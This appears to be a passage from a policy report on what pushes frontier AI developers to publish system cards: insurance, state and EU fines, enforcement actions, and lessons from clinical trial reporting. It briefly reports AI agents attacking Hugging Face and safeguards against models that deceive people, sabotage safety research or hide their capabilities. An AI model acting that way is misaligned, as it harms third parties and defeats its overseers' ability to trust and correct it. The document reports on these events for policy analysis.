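It isn't clear how many insurers use Verisk's AI exclusion forms. In July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, saying more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. George Lewin-Smith had earlier predicted that 95% would do so immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells insurance to businesses that lose their AI coverage.

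The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, and over the insured company's own AI policies and procedures. McMullin points out that many AI lawsuits concern what a company told its shareholders. With an exclusion this wide, insurers that cover directors no longer have a reason to check whether those statements were accurate.

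Some older policies cover AI only because nobody thought to exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. The insurer then pays regardless of how well the model was documented. A system card can affect the price only if an insurer knowingly accepts the risk and distinguishes between models. McMullin expects some insurers to accept the risk knowingly and charge more for it, partly because businesses now use AI so widely that policies with aggressive exclusions may be hard to sell.

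### What specialist insurers ask for

Testudo prepared to sell insurance for generative AI through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Before the launch, Independent Agent reported that the policy would cover faulty output, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data, without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Avoiding such audits is a selling point, but it also suggests that Testudo didn't plan to examine closely the models its customers use. The policy's final wording may differ from the seller's plans. Munich Re and Armilla, another specialist, have also introduced cover for generative AI.

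AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to certification of AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks for a business. Such certification covers the finished agent, including the instructions and restrictions its seller has added. The underlying model's system card could help the seller prepare, but it can't show how the finished agent behaves.

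Underwriters may still ask for a system card in private. Application forms and negotiations are usually confidential, so published descriptions can't show whether a card has ever lowered a premium. A developer could also give an underwriter more detail in confidence, as it might for a large customer.

### Cover for frontier developers

Testudo's product was for businesses that use AI. It excluded both developers and companies that customize a large model to build their own product, on the grounds that traditional technology policies already cover firms that sell software.

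That cover appears to be small compared with what frontier developers might owe. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential losses. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion for which Anthropic settled a copyright case.

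PYMNTS reported that Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said the insurance market lacked "enough capacity" for AI model providers. OpenAI had discussed insuring itself through a "captive", an insurance company it would own and fund with investors' money. A captive has little use for a public system card, because its parent already has the test results. Bearing its own losses would give OpenAI a reason to make its models safer, but not to publish anything.

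These reports date from 2025 and mostly concern copyright, so they are weak evidence about insurance against a cyberattack or a biological disaster. But they suggest that insurers probably had little influence over frontier developers' documentation then, because an insurer that covers only a small part of a company's possible losses can't demand much in return.

### Maximum fines in California, New York and Europe

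Governments have been more specific than insurers about what a missing document costs.

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforced by | Fines available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

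Both American maximums were once ten times as high. California legislators cut theirs from $10 million to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York made similar changes, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original RAISE Act set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, required annual audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments lowered the fines and removed the audit requirement and the ban.

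Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $47 billion in May 2026, or $1 million about every 11 minutes. A repeat offense in New York would cost it 34 minutes of revenue. Three percent of $47 billion is about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

The European figure overestimates what Anthropic could have owed, because the EU calculates the limit from turnover in the previous financial year, and a fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it earned that year. If the previous year's turnover had been $10 billion (an invented figure), the limit would have been $300 million.

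A company considering whether to break the rules would also allow for the chance of getting away with it. With F for the fine and p for the chance of having to pay it, the expected penalty is

p × F

If p is 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000 for one violation in California and about $70 million in Europe at the run-rate figure. In the earlier invented example, a developer lost $30 million by holding back a model for ten days to finish its card. One California fine wouldn't deter that developer from launching without the card, even if the fine were certain. The European maximum of $1.4 billion would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 2%, but a regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a document ten days late.

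The California figure depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, bases the amount on severity but doesn't specify whether a card published ten days late counts as one violation or ten. Ten violations would allow a fine of $10 million, which is still less than the cost of waiting. The clause applies only to large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to publish the basic report required of them.

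Small fines can still motivate developers to comply when compliance is cheap. A developer that has finished its tests might need two weeks of staff time to summarize them, costing perhaps $20,000. An expected penalty of $50,000 would justify that cost. On these figures, SB 53 gives a developer a financial reason to write the summary, but not to delay a launch for it.

The much larger European fine, 3% of turnover, applies mostly to the Model Report that developers give the regulator. It gives them a strong reason to write that report carefully, but little reason to publish a careful system card.

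### The chance of being caught

The 5% was only an assumption, and the real chance must vary with the kind of failure. Anyone can see online that a model has no card on launch day. A false statement about a test is much harder to detect, because outsiders don't have the results. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

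Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a developer needs to persuade just one office that a case isn't worth bringing. Congress may also override state AI laws, as Cooley notes the White House has urged it to do. A company that expects this has less reason to fear a lawsuit that might take years. In medicine, too, regulators could impose large fines for missing trial results but long did not.

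States can improve their chances of finding violations. California's SB 53 protects employees who report them, whereas the amended RAISE Act dropped its whistleblower section. New York has instead created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded partly by fees from large developers. The office can write rules and consider additional publication requirements. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a law that relies on companies to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to verify it. Ziosi also concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models.

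### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first prominent accusation under the law, and it concerned a model that had a system card. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and they can be fined if they don't.

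*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a High level of cyber capability, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the Midas Project saw no sign that the company had put those safeguards in place before release.

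OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the model's system card. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

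The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous. He had an interest in seeing the law applied, and OpenAI had an interest in reading it narrowly.

OpenAI's defense would be stronger if the company had published its interpretation before it had a model to apply it to. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so OpenAI could have lawfully dropped the requirement. But the complaint doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need the safeguards under OpenAI's reading.

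The case also gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company, at minimum, to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A promise of only "appropriate safeguards" would be very hard to violate.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Other companies therefore couldn't tell whether the state had rejected the complaint, was still considering it or had never examined it, and they learned little about how likely a fine was.

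### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of September he served the company with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organizations and published its findings.

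Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists the grounds as public nuisance and violation of a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither ground depends on whether a company published a system card on time.

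California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Legislators had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident before passing the bill. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Other states also rely on older laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued in June under its deceptive trade practices law, among other grounds, and sought up to $10,000 per violation. That penalty is a hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but a state may allege many more violations. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users (an invented number), the total could reach $1 billion.

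These laws could therefore cost a company far more than SB 53. SB 53 penalizes a developer that publishes nothing, whereas a deception claim is easiest to bring against a developer that published something too reassuring. The simplest way to limit both risks is to publish a short card on time, with few claims about safety.

### Rewards for cooperating with regulators

The EU rewards developers that sign its Code of Practice. The European Commission has promised them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that comply in their own way. The AI Act also tells the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code can also allow an extra 15 business days for a Model Report, which is a more concrete benefit.

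Because the maximum fine is so large, a reduction for signing the Code is worth having. If signing cut an expected penalty of $70 million by a fifth, it would save the developer $14 million. But nobody can calculate the actual reduction until the Commission has fined both signatories and non-signatories. The promised benefits did not persuade every large developer to accept the whole Code. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The benefits also reward cooperation with the regulator, and developers can cooperate without publishing much.

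California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, offers much less than a safe harbor, though it resembles one. It creates a system for approving independent organizations to audit AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary, and the law doesn't require developers to be audited.

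If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The company can cite the audit in court and still lose. Suppose it faces a $50 million claim with a 30% chance of losing. An audit that cuts that chance to 27% reduces expected damages by $1.5 million, whereas complete protection would reduce them by $15 million. The audit could also hurt the company if it recorded a weakness that the company then failed to fix.

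The legal benefit also doesn't depend on publication. Approved auditors must report each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings about a particular company. The state has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for approving auditors, so developers may wait more than a year for this modest advantage.

Insurers might find these audits more useful than courts do. The law forbids auditors to accept payment that depends on the result, and an audit would give an underwriter an assessment by someone other than the developer, which a system card usually can't. An insurer could make an audit a condition of cover, but it could accept the report in confidence.

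## Clinical trial reporting before and after it became a legal duty

SB 53 is less than a year old and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect, so there is little evidence yet of how a legal duty changes AI documentation. There is more evidence from medicine. The United States has required companies and researchers to publish the results of many clinical trials since 2007, and studies have repeatedly measured how many comply.

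### Why companies withheld results

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, often by comparing it with a placebo or an older treatment. The company that pays for a trial usually controls the data, and a bad result can reduce sales of a drug already on the market. Before companies had a legal duty to publish, they could keep such results to themselves. Doctors often didn't know a trial had taken place, so they had no reason to be suspicious. In Dye's terms, they couldn't tell a company with a bad result from one with no result.

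*Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed trial results, which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) increased suicidal thoughts in children. The settlement doesn't establish motive, but an internal memo from 1998 is stronger evidence of it. The Canadian Medical Association Journal reported in 2004 that staff at the company's predecessor wrote in the memo that it would be commercially unacceptable to state that the drug had not been shown to work in children. No comparable internal record has emerged for a missing system card.

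Selective publication misleads doctors even if every published trial is accurate, a distortion researchers call publication bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs ten trials of equal size. In five, the drug helps ten more patients in every 100 than a placebo does, and in the other five it makes no difference. The true benefit is about five patients in 100, but if the company publishes only the five trials that showed a benefit, doctors will believe it is ten. If the drug also causes an equally serious harm in seven patients out of 100, doctors will prescribe it when they should not.

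Goldacre (2015) wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that, according to the best available evidence, doctors, researchers and patients routinely had no access to the methods and results of clinical trials.

### What the law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires results to be reported for "applicable clinical trials", and a detailed rule took effect on January 18, 2017. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices. A trial must also have a link to the United States, such as an American site or a product made there and exported for research, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies of a drug, and feasibility studies of devices are exempt. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design,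 conduct, and results* explains that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the government's register, ClinicalTrials.gov, therefore fall outside the law.

Each trial has one "responsible party", usually the sponsor (the company or institution that started the trial), though a sponsor can pass the role to the lead researcher. The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and state which outcomes the trial will measure and when. It must report the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

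Sponsors report results in standard tables. Relias Media's *Highlights from Final Rule on Clinical Trial Results Submissions* lists the contents: how many participants entered and left each group, their characteristics, the main and secondary outcomes, and any appropriate statistical tests. Separate tables give deaths from any cause, serious harms, and other harms that affected at least 5% of a group. Sponsors must also submit the full protocol and the plan for analyzing the data. If a sponsor reports only favorable outcomes, readers can see which ones are missing because the sponsor named them all when it registered the trial.

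A company can delay reporting its results if the FDA has not approved the product for any use and the company is seeking approval or may seek it later, according to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register. A company can also delay reporting when it seeks approval for a new use of an existing product. These delays generally end two years after the company certifies that it qualifies. Sponsors can also ask for an extension for good cause.

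Under the 2017 rule, the duty to report results also covers products that the FDA has not approved. Otherwise, doctors and rival researchers might never hear about a drug that failed. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. The FDA still exempts trials from that period if it never approved the product.

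McDermott describes a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding. If the responsible party doesn't correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice, the FDA can add up to $10,000 for each further day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts the current daily maximum at $15,107. After 67 days at that rate, a sponsor would owe more than SB 53's maximum for one violation, and after a year it would owe about $5.5 million. The government can also withhold research grants and seek an injunction or criminal prosecution.

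### How many trials report

Few sponsors complied at first. Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law very probably covered. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, sponsors posted results for 13.4% of these trials within a year and for 38.3% by late September 2013. The most recent trials had only about a year to report by then, so the 38.3% figure would have risen with more time.

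DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41%) within a year, according to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. The trade publication Clinical Trials Arena put the share with no reported results at 36%.

In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of studies that were past their deadline and "highly likely" to fall under the rule had no results on the register. It did not say how many studies it had analyzed or how many had reported on time.

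| Analysis | Trials | Reported within a year | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327, completed 2008–2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209, due by September 2019 | 41% | 64% |
| FDA | Number not stated, overdue in 2026 | Not stated | 70.4% |

The three analyses identified covered trials in different ways, so the exact differences between their figures mean little. If the last two were comparable, the share of trials with no results would have fallen by about one percentage point a year. The share reported within a year understates compliance, because some sponsors who reported later had permission to delay. Reporting still clearly became much more common, but roughly three trials in ten had no results 19 years after Congress passed the law.

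Comparing trials within one field gives a better idea of the legal duty's effect. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at 811 completed trials of a family of diabetes drugs. Sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered (89%), but for only 177 of the other 687 (26%). Some of this gap would probably exist without the law, because the covered trials have American links and may more often belong to large companies with staff to post results.

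Many trial results can go unposted where the law mostly doesn't apply, as happened at British universities. In October 2020, the 30 universities in the study of UK reporting had 1,468 trials on the American register whose results were overdue, and US law covered only four of them. When the universities posted results, they took 981 days on average. They may have published some of the missing results in journals, but a journal article doesn't have to include every outcome and harm required in the register's tables.

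Fewer than half of the European drug trials legally required to post results had fully complied on time, according to a 2026 preprint covered in Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some sponsors had uploaded nothing. Others had redacted the data, or submitted a summary that omitted the number of participants or said that the analysis was still under way. European rules also require a summary for lay readers, so a sponsor with a good scientific summary could still fail by omitting the lay one. Late, thin and missing reports, the same failures found in AI documentation, therefore also occur under a legal duty.

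### Companies and universities

Most studies have found that companies report trial results more often than universities, which seldom have a drug to sell. This suggests that sponsors don't leave out results mainly to protect sales. According to the blog Journal Metrics, 41.5% of industry-funded trials had results on the register five years after completion, compared with 27.7% of those with academic or other government funding. These figures appear to come from Anderson and colleagues. DeVito and colleagues also found that universities, hospitals and government bodies broke the rules more often than companies did. In Saudi Arabia, where most trials probably fall outside the US law, companies had posted results for 48% of their completed trials and other sponsors for 4%, according to *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*.

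Cancer trials are an exception. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found results for 64.0% of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research, and 55.8% of industry-funded trials. Another analysis counted conference presentations and journal articles as well as the register. NIH-funded and industry-funded trials had reported about equally often within a year (42% and 43%), but NIH-funded trials were ahead by 73% to 63% after three years, according to Healio's *Results from nearly half of oncology trials unreported within 3 years* (2023). Trials with other academic or nonprofit funding lagged behind industry's. So universities can report well when a funder insists on it, as the NIH does for every trial it funds, including early ones that the law exempts.

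Industry usually leads, most plausibly because of staff and routine. According to Journal Metrics, drug companies have whole departments for dealing with the FDA, while academic researchers tend to move on to the next trial with nobody to handle the paperwork from the last. Stanford's medical school set up a central office to address this and sent department chairs regular reports on compliance. In *2557 Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018), who worked at Stanford, describe a "dramatic turnaround" within 17 months. The NIH was tightening its own policy at around the same time, so the office may not explain all of the improvement. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey which found that academic centers were devoting more resources to the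 task than they had six years earlier.

Lawyers who advise sponsors also blame disorganization. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) accept that a few sponsors may hide bad results, but in their experience most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that two Hogan Lovells lawyers said researchers often don't know about the duty because they are focused on journal publication. These lawyers have firsthand knowledge of the problem, but their clients benefit if regulators believe the innocent explanation.

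Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, took the opposite view when the agency announced its 2026 figures, saying that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavorable results. The 29.6% figure can't settle the disagreement, because a forgotten trial and a hidden one look the same on the register. A better test would compare results that sponsors posted late, or only after a warning, with results they posted on time. If the late results were consistently worse for the sponsor's product, disorganization alone would be a poor explanation for the delays.

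Companies seem to be good at following rules that apply to them but uninterested in going further, so industry's lead also doesn't show that they like openness. *Availability of consent forms in ClinicalTrials.gov for industry-sponsored trials* looked at the forms that volunteers sign before joining a trial. Since January 2019, federal rules have required researchers to post these forms for federally funded trials, but not for purely commercial ones. Among trials that started after that date, 21% of the federally funded ones had a form on the register, compared with 0.6% of industry's, even though companies could have uploaded the forms in minutes. The federal figure understates compliance, since researchers can post the forms elsewhere and many of the trials have not finished recruiting.

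Frontier developers resemble drug companies more than universities, because they have lawyers, launch products repeatedly and can afford specialist staff. If routine explains much of why drug companies report trial results better than universities do, developers should publish system cards more punctually as they get used to producing them. OpenAI's record from 2025 to 2026 fits this, though SB 53 took effect during the same period and could also explain it.

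### Many reminders and no fines

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not passed the register's quality checks. It described the messages as a chance to comply voluntarily before it considered further action.

The formal procedure is slower. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing when it reviews the case, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance, which gives the responsible party another 30 days to submit them. The agency decides whether to seek a fine only after that (Clinical Research News, *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results*, 2020).

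McDermott counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013, or about 18 a year, along with eight formal notices and no fines. The messages of March 2026 concerned about 13 times as many trials as all those preliminary notices. The agency has since sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

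The formal notices gave the agency several opportunities to impose fines, but the column for fines on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page is empty. The page lists a response letter for six of the first eight cases, dated between 108 and 304 days after the notice. If those six sponsors had remained in violation until the date of the letter, fines of $10,000 a day after the first 30 days would have come to between $780,000 and $2.7 million each, though some may have posted their results well before then.

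The FDA explained its reluctance in its 2024 answer to a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines. UAEM had asked for at least 250 preliminary notices a year, and for fines on sponsors that ignored a formal one. The FDA (2024) refused both requests. It wrote that no software could reliably identify the trials the law covered, so staff had to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, it would have to prove the violation, possibly at a hearing before a judge, and the sponsor could then appeal twice. The agency preferred to use its limited staff time where it expected the greatest benefit to public health.

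The agency also argued that warnings work. By December 2023, all five sponsors that had received a formal notice had resolved their cases, and more than 430 inspections had found few violations. If nearly every sponsor complies after a letter, a lack of fines could be a sign of success. But these results are weak evidence about sponsors that never receive a letter, and inspected sponsors may be better organized than those that have forgotten their trials. For most sponsors, the expected penalty in the earlier formula, p × F, was close to zero because p was close to zero, so raising the maximum fine would hardly have changed it.

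UAEM did win one concession. The FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices and posted all the existing ones in December 2023. Publishing a notice costs the agency much less than holding a hearing, and a company looking for investors may fear the publicity more than a fine that the agency has never imposed.

### What journals, funders and trackers changed

Since the FDA never fined anyone, other pressures may explain part of the improvement. They mostly affected different steps.

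Medical journals had the most influence on registration. Many leading journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which a trial is considered for publication only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone (*Clinical trial registration and reporting*). Researchers need publications for their careers, so breaking this rule immediately harms their prospects, without a regulator or hearing. *Linking ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed to Track Results of Interventional Human Clinical Trials* credits both the journals' policy and the legal mandates with making advance registration standard. But the journals' rule doesn't require anyone to post results on the register, so it can't directly explain why more sponsors now do.

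Funders can also withhold funding that researchers need. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), a public funder, requires researchers to register the trials it funds. Of the trials it first funded in 2022, 91.9% were registered and the rest had not started recruiting, according to CIHR's *Clinical Trial Registration and Results Disclosure Policy*. The record of NIH-funded cancer trials suggests that funders can influence the reporting of results too.

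Public trackers make failures to report results easy to find. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs one, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. It ranks sponsors, lists overdue trials and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. UAEM used its data to contact 39 sponsors with many missing results. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors improved notably and others got worse, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). UAEM had no comparison group of similar sponsors it did not contact, so it is unclear how much of this small gain came from the campaign.

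It is hard to divide the credit for results reporting because the detailed federal rule and the NIH's stricter policy both took effect in January 2017, and the tracker followed soon afterwards. Even without fines, the law contributed by setting a deadline for the tracker to measure against and giving university administrators a reason to hire staff.

AI has no close equivalent of the journals' rule, since developers don't need an editor's permission to release a model. The nearest equivalent would be a large cloud marketplace refusing to list any model without a system card. The developer would lose sales immediately, and the marketplace would only have to check that the card existed.

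### How far the comparison with AI holds

Proposals for AI have borrowed more from the FDA's power to approve drugs than from its reporting rule. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), for example, used the agency's oversight of medicine to suggest how governments could regulate large AI models. Among the proposals described earlier, the closest to trial registration is annawang's plan to file fingerprints of model versions with an auditor. However, a fingerprint wouldn't show which tests the developer had planned.

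Registration matters a great deal in medicine because it lets outsiders know that a result should exist. An AI safety framework that names its tests can partly serve the same purpose. A register could go further by recording, before each test begins, the model version, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous. Developers could still report tests they thought of during an evaluation if they labelled them as unplanned, as trial researchers do with unplanned analyses.

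A trial also has a defined end, and the reporting deadline runs from it. AI testing often continues after launch, and developers keep changing the model. The deadline could run from launch well enough, since everyone can observe it and the American AI laws already use deployment this way. But medicine's one-year allowance would be far too long. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about ten months after releasing it, so a report due after a year would have described a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

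AI tests lack a standard form, but the differences in what developers measure needn't prevent one. Clinical trials measure outcomes as different as blood sugar and survival, and the same tables accommodate them. The reporting rule doesn't govern how sponsors design or conduct a trial, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) points out. A form for AI could likewise record how many times the model attempted each task, which tools it had and whether its safeguards were on, without prescribing the tasks. It would make weak tests easier to recognize without requiring developers to improve them.

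The largest difference between medicine and AI is that a drug company has to run trials to win market approval, whether or not it must later publish the results, while an AI developer can often skip an optional test. A duty to publish is therefore more likely to discourage testing in AI than in medicine, as the economic models of mandatory disclosure predict. In the approval process, the regulator also receives the full data, even when the public never sees it. Companies that apply must certify that they have met their reporting duties, which may be one reason they report more often than universities do.

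The FDA can also ask for further studies when it approves a drug. A July 2026 study found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned, and that most of the results were public (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Study*). State regulators have no comparable leverage over AI developers, so the reporting rates in medicine may be higher than a publication duty alone would achieve for AI.

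In other respects, AI should be easier to police. The FDA deals with thousands of sponsors, some of them defunct, and must read confidential files to find out whether the law covers a trial. Only a small number of companies train frontier models. If they released a hypothetical 60 covered models a year, one official could check every launch for a card. Overdue trial results can go unnoticed for years, whereas reporters were asking about Grok 4's missing card within about a week.
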